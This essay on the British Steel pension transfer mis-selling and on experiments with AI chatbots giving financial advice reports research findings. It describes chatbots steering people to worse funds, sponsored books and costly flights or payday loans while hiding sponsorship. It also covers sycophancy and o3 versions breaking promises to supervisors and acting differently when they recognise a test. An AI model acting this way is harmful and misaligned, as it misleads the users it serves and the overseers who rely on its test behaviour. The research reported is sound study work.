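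"Lose everything" was false. A steelworker aged 50 who had earned a pension of £10,000 a year from the age of 65 would still get £10,000, with smaller increases, if he joined BSPS2 and it went ahead. If BSPS2 failed to start, he would get £9,000 from the PPF, also with smaller increases. Either pension would be paid for the rest of his life, so he could run out of money only by taking the option Reynolds was recommending.

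Reynolds gave the FCA a different account. He said he had advised most of these clients to stay, but they had been "adamant" about leaving because they wanted flexible access, better death benefits or an earlier retirement. His written records supported him. An adviser had to send each client a suitability report, a letter giving the recommendation and the reasons for it. In 20 of the 23 British Steel files the FCA looked at, the recommendation had identical or very similar wording, which the notice quotes at length.

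The reports usually advised the client not to take benefits before the scheme's normal retirement age, and concluded that a transfer "should not be undertaken". They then stated that the client had already made up their mind and had instructed Active Wealth only to act as an intermediary and find a suitable provider. None of the 23 reports matched the spoken advice that clients described.

Advisers sometimes have an "insistent client", who goes ahead with a transfer against a recommendation to stay, and the rules allow this. Active Wealth's letters recorded people as insistent clients when they believed they were following their adviser's recommendation. Even if twenty clients had all insisted on leaving, they are unlikely to have used the same words.

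The letters came too late to serve as a warning. Active Wealth's policy was to give clients the letter at or before the meeting where they signed. In most cases the firm sent it only after taking steps to move the client's money, and some clients said they never received one. A client who read the letter carefully would have found advice to stay in a scheme he had probably already left.

Active Wealth had produced misleading paperwork before. When it put earlier clients into a portfolio of mini-bonds, it had to explain on the application form why such a risky investment suited them. The FCA checked the forms of 18 clients and found that Active Wealth had given a "high" tolerance for risk as a reason on all of them. The firm's own assessments had rated seven of these clients lower, including three as "cautious" and one as "very cautious". One client was retired, depended on his pension for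 income and had never invested in property or land, but Active Wealth wrote on his form that he usually invested in them. Because the firm falsified the clients' own characteristics, the clients were the people best placed to notice, if anyone had explained the forms to them.

### The exit fees

The two funds that Active Wealth recommended to most of its British Steel clients charged investors for leaving early. The fee was 5% in the first year and fell by one percentage point a year, to zero after the fifth. A client with £400,000 in the funds would pay £20,000 to leave in the first year and £4,000 in the fifth, assuming the value did not change.

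The exit fee appeared in the funds' official documents, but Reynolds did not properly explain it to clients. When some of them asked him directly, he lied, saying either that there was no exit fee or that it would not apply as long as they stayed with Active Wealth. The second answer also gave them a reason not to change adviser.

The FCA concluded that Reynolds did this to secure the commission. The fee also meant that a steelworker who realised within a year that he had made a mistake had to pay to get out of the investment, and he still could not return to the British Steel scheme. Tapper found first-year penalties of between 5% and 10% in other funds that steelworkers ended up in. He said that members were confused about what they had invested in and had little idea what they were paying.

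Shortly before the tribunal hearing, Reynolds dropped his challenge to the findings about his conduct. In *Darren Antony Reynolds v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal agreed with a description of his business as corrupt in every aspect. The facts are therefore about as secure as they could be without recordings, but they don't represent the whole market. The FCA's *Tribunal upholds ban and fines for corrupt and dishonest adviser* quotes Therese Chambers, a head of enforcement at the regulator, who called his misconduct the worst in all the British Steel cases. If the FCA's estimate is right, more than 3,000 members who never dealt with Active Wealth received unsuitable advice from firms that mostly did nothing so crude.

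### Why clients believed their advisers

Members had good reasons to trust their adviser. The law required them to take advice, which felt like an official safeguard and was meant to be one. The adviser was on the FCA's public register, and the scheme's administrators checked that registration before releasing any money. Mulholland told MPs that the administrators could confirm that a member had taken advice from an authorised person but could not judge whether the advice was any good. Nobody in this process had checked the recommendation itself, though a steelworker could reasonably assume that someone had.

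The register was also hard to use. Caddy found an adviser there who seemed qualified, and learned only by opening further menus that the entry included the word "restricted".

Personal recommendations counted for even more. Neilly, whose adviser was a member of his family, told MPs that you had to trust the adviser "over 100%", and that he was leaving it to the adviser to produce the suitability report and make the transfer possible. He was happy with the service but, in his own words, "not liking the decision". He seems to have seen the report mainly as the document that would let him transfer, although it was supposed to help him decide whether he should.

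In the week before the hearing, Community surveyed its members in the steel industry and got more than 500 replies. Of those who had taken transfer advice, 92% believed that their adviser had their best interests at heart. McDiarmid offered this as a sign that the problem might be narrower than the headlines suggested. The high figure may partly reflect union members having chosen their advisers more carefully than others did.

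But both percentages can be right. Suppose 92% of everyone who transferred trusted their adviser, and the FCA is right that 46% received unsuitable advice. Even if every client who distrusted their adviser was badly advised, they would account for only 8 of the 46 points. The other 38 points, more than four in five of those badly advised, would be people who trusted their adviser. The survey was small, members chose whether to answer, and some were still waiting for their transfers to finish, so the true share who trusted their adviser could well be lower. It would have to be far lower before a client's trust was a useful guide to the quality of the advice.

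Members' trust in their advisers could last for years. In February 2021, more than three years after the transfers, the FCA asked former members about their experiences. One member thought the adviser had taken advantage of their fears. Another did not know whether the advice had been bad, and did not want to complain because it would be awkward with the adviser. The FCA found that this uncertainty and discomfort were both common.

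Some clients were right to trust their advisers. The firms themselves judged about half of the advice suitable, and the regulator judged slightly more than half suitable. The firm that turned Caddy away because it was full was probably one of the careful ones. Members could not easily tell careful advisers from careless ones, because both appeared on the same register and came recommended by workmates. A client who wanted to leave the scheme would often have found the careless adviser more agreeable.

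### What a competent adviser would have done

Tapper had complained that some advisers went along with members' anger. Reynolds invented a threat, but these advisers only had to write down what the client said he wanted and recommend the product that provided it. The FCA's experts called this "order-taking", and their report describes what the advisers should have done instead.

An adviser should have started with the client's fears and checked them. A member who thought the pension was about to disappear needed to hear what the Pension Protection Fund would pay, in pounds, at the age he hoped to retire. The experts recognised that stress and distrust were pushing members towards a transfer, and they expected advisers to allow for this while still looking at the facts dispassionately. They applied the same reasoning to members afraid of losing their jobs. Someone who may soon stop earning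 and saving will normally depend more on the guaranteed pension, so that fear is a reason to keep it, except in an emergency.

The adviser next had to find out what "control" and "flexibility" meant to this client, and whether he needed them or merely liked the sound of them. Neilly had a real and specific aim, which was to stop work before he was 65. But members could also retire early under BSPS2 or the PPF, and for some early retirees the PPF would have paid more. Others could have lived on separate savings for the first few years and left the guaranteed pension untouched. An adviser had to work out each of these options and compare it with a transfer, which might still have been the better choice. Neilly mentioned that the company was offering shifts of two or three days a week, and the experts accepted that going part-time could support a case for transferring, provided the pot was big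 enough to last. Whether his transfer was suitable depends on figures that he did not give MPs.

The experts thought BSPS2 was usually the best choice for a member who was years from retirement and had no clear plans. It kept the guaranteed income and the right to transfer later, although probably for less money. From October 2017, when the trustees' packs confirmed that members would be able to transfer out of BSPS2, any adviser could have explained this to members who felt they had to transfer now or lose the chance.

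The experts were writing in 2022 on the FCA's instructions. By then it was clear how badly things had gone, and describing ideal advice is easier than giving it to a queue of clients in the weeks before Christmas. The experts made some allowance for this, and accepted that full details of BSPS2 were not available at first. But their main standard, that a transfer was unsuitable unless the adviser could clearly show otherwise, was already in the FCA's guidance in 2017.

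Al Cunningham, an adviser whom Tapper praised to MPs, applied that guidance with a question. When a client asked whether to transfer, he replied, "What makes you special?" The client then had to explain why he would do better than the scheme. Some people had a good answer, such as a serious illness or a second secure pension. Many steelworkers who had spent their whole careers with one employer and expected little other income would have struggled to find one. The experts admitted that such conversations could be uncomfortable for both sides, and an adviser on the usual terms would lose the fee if he persuaded the client to stay.

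## What chatbots do when told to favour one product

A chatbot earns no fee, but a bank that makes more money from one fund than from another can instruct its chatbot to recommend the more profitable one. Customers will see the recommendation but not the instruction. Researchers have tested such instructions with index funds, e-books and airline tickets, but not with pension transfers.

The experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) most resembles the pension cases, because the researchers gave a chatbot and human advisers the same job and could tell for certain when the advice was bad. It ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom played investors.

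### Two funds that track the same index

In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of play money, worth 25p, and decided how much to put into an index fund. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. At the end, the researchers paid investors what they had accumulated.

Investors set the amount before seeing the exact fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final balance, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

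Someone who invests 100 units a period with A gets 98 of them into the index and keeps 91% of whatever they grow to, which is equivalent to investing 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units free of charge. With B the figure is 94 × 0.97 = 91.18. The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so B pays more whether the market rises or falls. For someone who invests 40 units, A gives 38 × 0.91 = 34.58 and B gives 34 × 0.97 = 32.98, so A pays more. The two are equal when

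0.91 × (*x* − 2) = 0.97 × (*x* − 6), which gives *x* ≈ 66.7.

Investors could only choose whole numbers, so one fund was always better and the other was dominated, whatever the investor's attitude to risk. A quick way to compare the funds is to add the percentage fee to the flat fee as a share of the payment. On a payment of 40 units, A costs 9% + 5% = 14% and B costs 3% + 15% = 18%.

Few people seem to have found the shortcut. Of the 300 investors who received no advice, 63.7% picked the better fund, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

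The other investors exchanged text messages with an adviser before choosing. A random draw decided which fund each adviser would promote. For some investors the adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers presented simply as an AI adviser. They told it the amount to be invested, both sets of fees and the fund to promote, but gave it no arguments. They had also checked that it could do the sums, and it was right 99% of the time when asked neutrally which fund was better.

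Other investors talked to the same chatbot but learned that it belonged to their bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. A third group talked to a human participant who could earn the same £2.50. Investors in both groups knew that someone's bonus depended on their choice, but not how big it was or which fund would trigger it. A small exploratory group of 200 investors talked to people registered as professional financial advisers on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants.

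The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Fewer than half of the investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund chose the better one. Those whose chatbot promoted the better fund benefited greatly from talking to it. If we average the two columns, about 61% of investors chose well with the neutral chatbot and 63% with the bank's, roughly the same as the 63.7% who did so alone. Most investors seem to have simply followed the chatbot's recommendation. If the conversations had taught them how to compare the fees, many would have rejected the worse fund even when the chatbot promoted it.

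The chatbots also moved people further than lay advisers did, by about 10 points when they promoted the better fund and 14 when they promoted the worse one. Their advantage over professionals is much less certain. When the worse fund was promoted, 34.8% of investors advised by either chatbot still chose the better one, against 38.4% of those advised by professionals, a gap that could easily be chance in a group of this size. When the better fund was promoted, 88.6% chose it with a chatbot and 82.2% with a professional, a difference that was only weakly significant. The experiment therefore suggests that chatbots are close to professionals at selling someone the worse fund, but it does not establish that they are better.

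### People who had chosen well on their own

Provider B was the better choice for the 1,203 investors who had put at least 67 units a period into the fund, a count that excludes those who talked to professionals. These investors tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7% of those without advice chose correctly. That share fell to about 48% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and to 70.5% with lay advisers.

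Greubel and colleagues take this as reason to doubt that financial literacy alone can protect people. But these investors may have understood less than their score suggests. Many people look for the lowest management fee, and B had the lower one, so following this rule led people who invested a large amount to the right choice and those who invested less to the wrong one. Only 28.1% of those who invested less chose correctly without advice. The chatbot may therefore have talked people out of a rule of thumb rather than a real understanding of the fees.

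This offers little reassurance about pensions. "Keep the guaranteed pension" is also a rule of thumb, which many members follow without knowing what their pension would cost to replace. An adviser who gives plausible reasons for an exception may persuade them to abandon the rule.

The investors who needed help gained most from honest advice. Among people who had invested smaller amounts, the share choosing correctly rose from 28.1% to 85.6% when the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund. A complete ban on chatbots in financial advice would remove this benefit.

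Investors could not easily tell good advice from bad. Their average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 out of 5 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm could treat unusually low satisfaction as a reason to check its advice. But few firms would be alarmed by an average of 3.75, and most British Steel members also thought well of their advisers.

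### Why chatbots out-persuaded people

Most investors sent only one message to their adviser, human or chatbot. The chatbot wrote longer replies than the humans and mentioned the fees more often, in 91% of conversations against 81%. Neither the types of argument nor the writing style accounted for its lead. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate every transcript for persuasiveness, and the ratings accounted for most of the lead. This is weak evidence because the same model had written half of what it was rating, though Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. The ratings also explain very little, since they show only that the more successful adviser was more persuasive.

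*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on political opinions, covering 18,978 conversations in which AI models or people tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

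The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached using the AI that had beaten them. This suggests the advantage comes from how much relevant information a model can supply in a short time. Reply length did not explain the chatbot's lead in the fund experiment, perhaps because there is little to say about two fees. There is far more to say about a pension, and most of it is hard for a client to check.

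*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) points out that many earlier comparisons of this kind gave the human persuaders little reason to try. Here they had £2.50 at stake for a few minutes' work in the fund experiment, and the best political persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. But all these conversations took place in writing. A pension adviser could sit down with a steelworker for an hour, and might be a relative or a friend of a workmate. No study has compared a chatbot with an adviser like that.

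### Sponsored books

The fund experiment offered two products, but a shopping assistant usually has thousands to choose from. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built an online bookshop with 5,495 real e-books and asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one to receive. They randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others.

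Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Others talked to one of five leading AI models. When the model put sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally, 26.8% chose a sponsored one, not a significant increase. When the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% did. The five models were about equally effective.

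The difference between 26.8% and 61.2% comes from instructing the chatbot to persuade rather than from the chat format, since moving from a search page to a conversation changed little.

The models rarely invented facts. They praised nearly all the sponsored books enthusiastically and told people why a particular one would suit them. But the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats and warnings to the other books, or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. A person could check every sentence about the chosen book and find nothing wrong, because the bias lay in what the model left out about the others.

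Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing, the share choosing sponsored books fell to 40.7%, still far above the share among people who used the search page, and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and people whom the chatbot had steered were no more likely than others to give theirs up. The researchers next told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. Among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by only about five points. They may have liked their book by then, and because sponsorship was random, it was no sign that the book was bad.

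Checking transcripts for manipulative language may not show how much a chatbot influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed investments, health or public policy with it. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when the researchers gave it a hidden goal, but the number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict how many people it influenced. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a test on one kind of decision may be a poor guide to another.

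### Whether a model will put a sponsor before the user

In both experiments the researchers told the chatbot firmly what to promote. A company might instead mention its commercial partners and let the model use its judgement. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models this way in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They told each model that it worked for a flight-booking site and encouraged, but did not require, it to favour certain airlines. A simulated customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

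Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A model might treat a person with a large transfer value as well off, even if the pension is nearly all they have.

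When customers asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. The models did not misstate facts about the flights, but on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most reluctant to recommend an expensive flight, but when it did mention a sponsored one, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. So a model that usually puts customers first may still not tell them about a conflict of interest.

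The most worrying test involved a customer in serious financial difficulty and a sponsor that sold payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. The researchers told the models to promote the lender only where necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, but every other model they tested recommended the loans in more than 60% of cases.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which were not in the original study. On average, those ten recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time and the payday lender 95.8% of the time. The general finding holds up, but the exact percentages are less reliable. A grading error in an early version of the replication software put the rate for the expensive flight at 4.7%. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight much less often than in the original study, possibly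 because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Companies have since replaced the leading models in both studies with newer ones, which may behave differently.

Companies can also instruct a model to put the customer first. This worked on most of the models Wu and colleagues tried, though seldom completely. It failed on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. A company that adds such an instruction still needs to test what its chatbot recommends.

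### Telling people about the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, whatever else it includes. The idea is that people who know an adviser stands to gain will treat the advice with caution but still use whatever is helpful in it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. They asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser, who might earn more if the guess was high. People who knew about the adviser's incentive did not discount the advice enough, and advisers who had disclosed their incentive gave more biased advice than those who had not.

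Suppose a jar holds £10 and the adviser suggests £14. A listener who doesn't know about the adviser's incentive might guess £13. If the adviser discloses the incentive and then suggests £18, the listener might take off £3 and guess £15. As these invented numbers illustrate, a listener can become more sceptical and still end up further from the truth.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some expect the client to discount what they say, so they exaggerate to compensate. Others feel that disclosing the conflict gives them permission to pursue their own interests.

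Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow it, because they did not want to deprive the adviser of the money. An adviser who tells a steelworker "I only get paid if you transfer" gives him useful information, but also tells him that keeping his pension will cost the adviser £6,000. Rejecting the advice can also feel like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, which adds to the pressure, according to *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018). People who like their adviser, or are related to them, probably feel this most.

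These effects are not universal. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers understood that clients came first, and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that laboratory results conflict, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Real conflicts are seldom that obvious, particularly when advisers believe what they are saying.

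### Why disclosure did little against chatbots

Most of these problems come from how people treat one another, so disclosure should work better with a chatbot. Few people worry about insulting software, and software does not feel entitled to something in return for being honest. In the bookshop, labelling the sponsored books hardly changed the chatbots' tactics, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

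But disclosure did not protect people there either. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each one "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a promoted book. That was 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fund experiment, 35.2% of investors chose the better fund when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse one, almost the same as the 34.4% who did so with the neutral chatbot.

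The bank told investors that it had an interest in their choice but not which fund it preferred, so they could not tell whether the advice they received was biased. Pension clients were better informed on this point, because an adviser on a contingent fee always gained from a transfer. But the labels in the bookshop identified the sponsored products, and they did not help much either.

Participants were poor at identifying which books the chatbot had pushed, even though those books were labelled. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot said. The chatbot's most effective tactic was to make the other, unlabelled books sound dull.

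There is also a simpler reason why knowing about a bias may not help. Someone who hears a biased estimate of the value of a jar of coins can lower it. Someone choosing between two funds has no figure to adjust and must either accept or reject the recommendation. To reject it sensibly they need another way to judge which fund is better, and people who have one are less likely to need an adviser. Similarly, a pension scheme member who knows that the adviser earns £6,000 from a transfer cannot work out from that whether he should transfer.

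Labels that only identify a chatbot as an AI are weaker still. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such labels on 1,500 British adults who discussed a political issue with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label would have given them little new information.

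A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This cut the effect to 6.3 points, the best result for disclosure in any of these chatbot experiments, probably because people learned what the chatbot was trying to do to them. However, an instruction to conceal is the kind of obvious bad faith that Cain and Banker consider unrealistic. A bank would be more likely to write that its assistant "may highlight partner products", and nobody has shown that disclosing such a sentence would work as well. Even when shown the full instructions, people moved half as far as they would have without any warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect such notices to work less well as people get used to them.

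Asking for a comparison had a much larger effect on the advice itself. When Maier and colleagues had their simulated customers ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the ten open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%, and the two OpenAI models never did. A $1,300 flight is harder to recommend just below a table that lists a similar one for $600. The study measured what the models recommended, not what people chose, and users have to know to ask for a comparison. The comparison also has to include the right figure, such as the replacement cost that pension transfer advisers have to work out.

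Disclosure may do more good through its effect on advisers. According to Medical Xpress (2014), Loewenstein and Sah found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A company can likewise choose whether its chatbot earns commission, and may turn the money down if it has to publish the commission. But this will work only if the disclosure rule covers every kind of payment. Otherwise companies can switch to products whose commission stays hidden, as the Indian insurance agents did.

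Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, recommends that a third party make the disclosure and that clients have time to think afterwards. Moore goes further in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* and concludes that regulators should concentrate on removing the conflicts themselves.

### How far the results apply to a pension

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. If the index grew at its average rate, choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9p, while the adviser or the bank stood to gain £2.50. Someone with a £300,000 transfer value has far more reason to check the arithmetic and ask other people. Yet the stakes were just as high for steelworkers, and many of them trusted the first adviser they could find. High stakes make people more careful, but also more anxious to find someone who seems to know the answer.

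Nearly all the participants were people who sign up for paid online studies, and those in the bookshop study were all regular e-book readers. Each person had only one short conversation with a chatbot. Someone might discuss a pension with an AI assistant for weeks and tell it about their health, family and fears. We can't tell from single conversations whether that person would notice a pattern in the assistant's advice or come to trust it more.

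The largest effects also came from models explicitly told to sell, and companies may not run their assistants this way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where to place adverts in chatbot conversations, reports that OpenAI and Perplexity have described leaving the chatbot's answer unchanged and showing any advert separately. The bookshop results suggest that this separation is valuable, because sponsored books gained little when the chatbot described them neutrally. But users cannot tell from the conversation whether a company follows such a policy.

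One experiment did use real pension savers and had no sponsor. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with defined contribution pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investments. Each then saw one of two portfolios that OpenAI models had drawn up from the same information, one much riskier than the other, and four in five changed their own. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios appeared in people's final choices, and adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

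Nobody had told these models to favour anything, but which model a saver happened to get still affected how much risk the saver took. Savers who changed their portfolios typically moved about halfway towards the recommendation, which is a sensible way to use advice you aren't sure about. A member deciding whether to give up a defined benefit pension usually can't do this, and has to either transfer or stay even if only half convinced.

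No participant in these studies had to make an irreversible choice with serious consequences. Greubel and colleagues propose a rule that would have prevented the bad advice in their experiment. A firm should not recommend a product if another gives the same benefits and always pays at least as much, unless the firm records why the client's circumstances change the answer. This would be easy to check automatically, but it would not stop an unsuitable pension transfer, because transferring can turn out better than staying. If a member dies at 66, for example, the family may be better off because of the transfer, and an adviser or chatbot can always mention that possibility.

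## Where an AI assistant resembles a paid adviser and where it does not

No chatbot has been tested on pension transfers, but people already take pension questions to AI assistants. In Yonder's survey for the FCA's Mills Review, 29% of those who had shopped for a pension or retirement savings in the past year had used AI to help. The figure was 34% for investments and 45% for debt advice, but only 8% for car and home insurance. The review concludes that demand is strongest where a decision feels complex or high-stakes. The pension figure comes from a small sample, since only about 250 of the 5,026 respondents had shopped for a pension or retirement savings, and about 73 of them had used AI.

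Among people who used AI to choose investments, 78% compared its advice with other sources and 18% followed its suggestion. Only 13% spoke to a real person at a financial firm or similar organisation. Checking elsewhere helps only if the other source is better, and the steelworkers mostly consulted each other.

The law still requires regulated advice before a member gives up DB benefits worth more than £30,000, so a general-purpose AI assistant can't take anyone through such a transfer on its own. Its influence comes earlier, while the member is deciding what to ask the adviser for. Debt advisers told the review that they had to steer some clients back to a safer course after the clients had taken wrong information from a general-purpose AI. People often keep relying on a false claim after someone has corrected it, and a pension adviser may face the same problem with a client who already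 believes wrong information from an AI.

### Where the money comes from

A pension adviser on a contingent fee earned about £6,000 if the client transferred and nothing if the client stayed. General-purpose assistants don't charge users this way, but some now carry advertising.

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them and they ran in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the August rate is less than a dollar a year per user, a much smaller incentive than £6,000. But that is an average, and a conversation about what to do with £300,000 is worth much more to an advertiser than one about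 what to cook.

ChatGPT may show adverts below its answers to people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the system chooses them partly by the context and intent of the current conversation. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that OpenAI began accepting more financial firms as advertisers in May 2026. OpenAI approves them one at a time, according to Search Engine Journal, and keeps adverts away from conversations about health and politics.

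The June version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* also lists "serious financial hardship" as a kind of personal vulnerability. A steelworker in 2017 who was frightened about his pension might not have counted, because he had a job and an offer of £400,000.

Advertisers in a conversation about a DB transfer would probably all benefit if the member transferred. Pension providers and investment platforms gain customers when people leave a scheme. Nobody makes a sale when a member stays, so there is little reason to pay for an advert recommending it. Even if every advert were honest and clearly labelled, the member would see only offers for what to do with his money after transferring.

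An advert below an AI assistant's answer is closer to a leaflet in an adviser's waiting room than to a commission, if the answer stays independent of the advert. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that this separation may not last, because a conversation can influence people far more subtly than a page of search results. The essay gives no example of an AI company taking money to change an answer, but it is right that the danger would lie in the conversation, since sponsored books in the online bookshop gained little until the chatbot started to promote them.

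A bank or pension company that runs its own assistant has a more familiar conflict. If a provider charges 0.4% a year on the pots it manages, it earns £1,200 in the first year from a member who transfers £300,000 and nothing from one who stays in the old scheme. The FCA's review warns that a firm's assistant could look neutral while steering people towards a sale, playing down exclusions, or encouraging them to go ahead when they need proper advice. It also warns that a comparison service could leave out providers without making this obvious, because a conversational answer may not show which ones are missing.

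The FCA at least requires these firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. A general-purpose assistant has less to gain from any one pension, but it may influence the decision without falling under those rules. In Yonder's survey, 63% of respondents were highly concerned that AI would recommend what benefits companies rather than what benefits them.

### Training that rewards approval

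Even an assistant with nothing to sell can pick up a bias in training. Companies commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and the company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with that model. If raters prefer the more agreeable answer even slightly, say 55 times out of 100, repeated adjustments can make the assistant far more agreeable than any rater intended.

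AI assistants can be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) summarises experiments on five assistants in which researchers changed only the opinion the user expressed alongside a question. The answers moved towards that opinion, which the researchers attributed partly to the preferences of human raters.

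Contingent fees could similarly bias pension advice by driving cautious advisers out of the market. In both cases, the bias can arise without anyone intending it.

Training can also teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it when its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

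The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

These versions had no safety training, and a coding task is very different from a conversation about retirement. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might respond to its grader in one kind of task and to signs of user satisfaction in ordinary chat. So although the study shows that good behaviour in front of a grader can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, it doesn't show that ChatGPT flatters pension savers.

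An inspector who read only Active Wealth's letters to its British Steel clients would have found cautious advice, whatever the advisers had said aloud. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the experiment as a test and chose the users' preference because they reasoned that graders would reward it. A company that tests its assistant on obviously artificial pension cases could likewise see better advice than its real users get.

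### Agreeing with a decision already made

An AI assistant most resembles a paid adviser when it goes along with a client's plan without questioning it. The FCA's experts criticised British Steel advisers for this "order-taking", which an assistant can also do because it requires no stake in the outcome. Suppose a member says that his employer is about to ruin his pension and that he has an offer of £400,000, then asks how to get the money out before Christmas. A reply could accurately and politely explain how to request the transfer value, find an adviser and choose a provider without addressing whether he should leave the scheme.

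There is some direct evidence that this happens with retirement questions. The consultancy Aon compared AI tools with human advice on retirement planning, and mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* reports that the tools were easy to steer into supporting whatever the customer was already set on. The tools also made some calculations that were too simple or wrong, and presented factual errors confidently. The report gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

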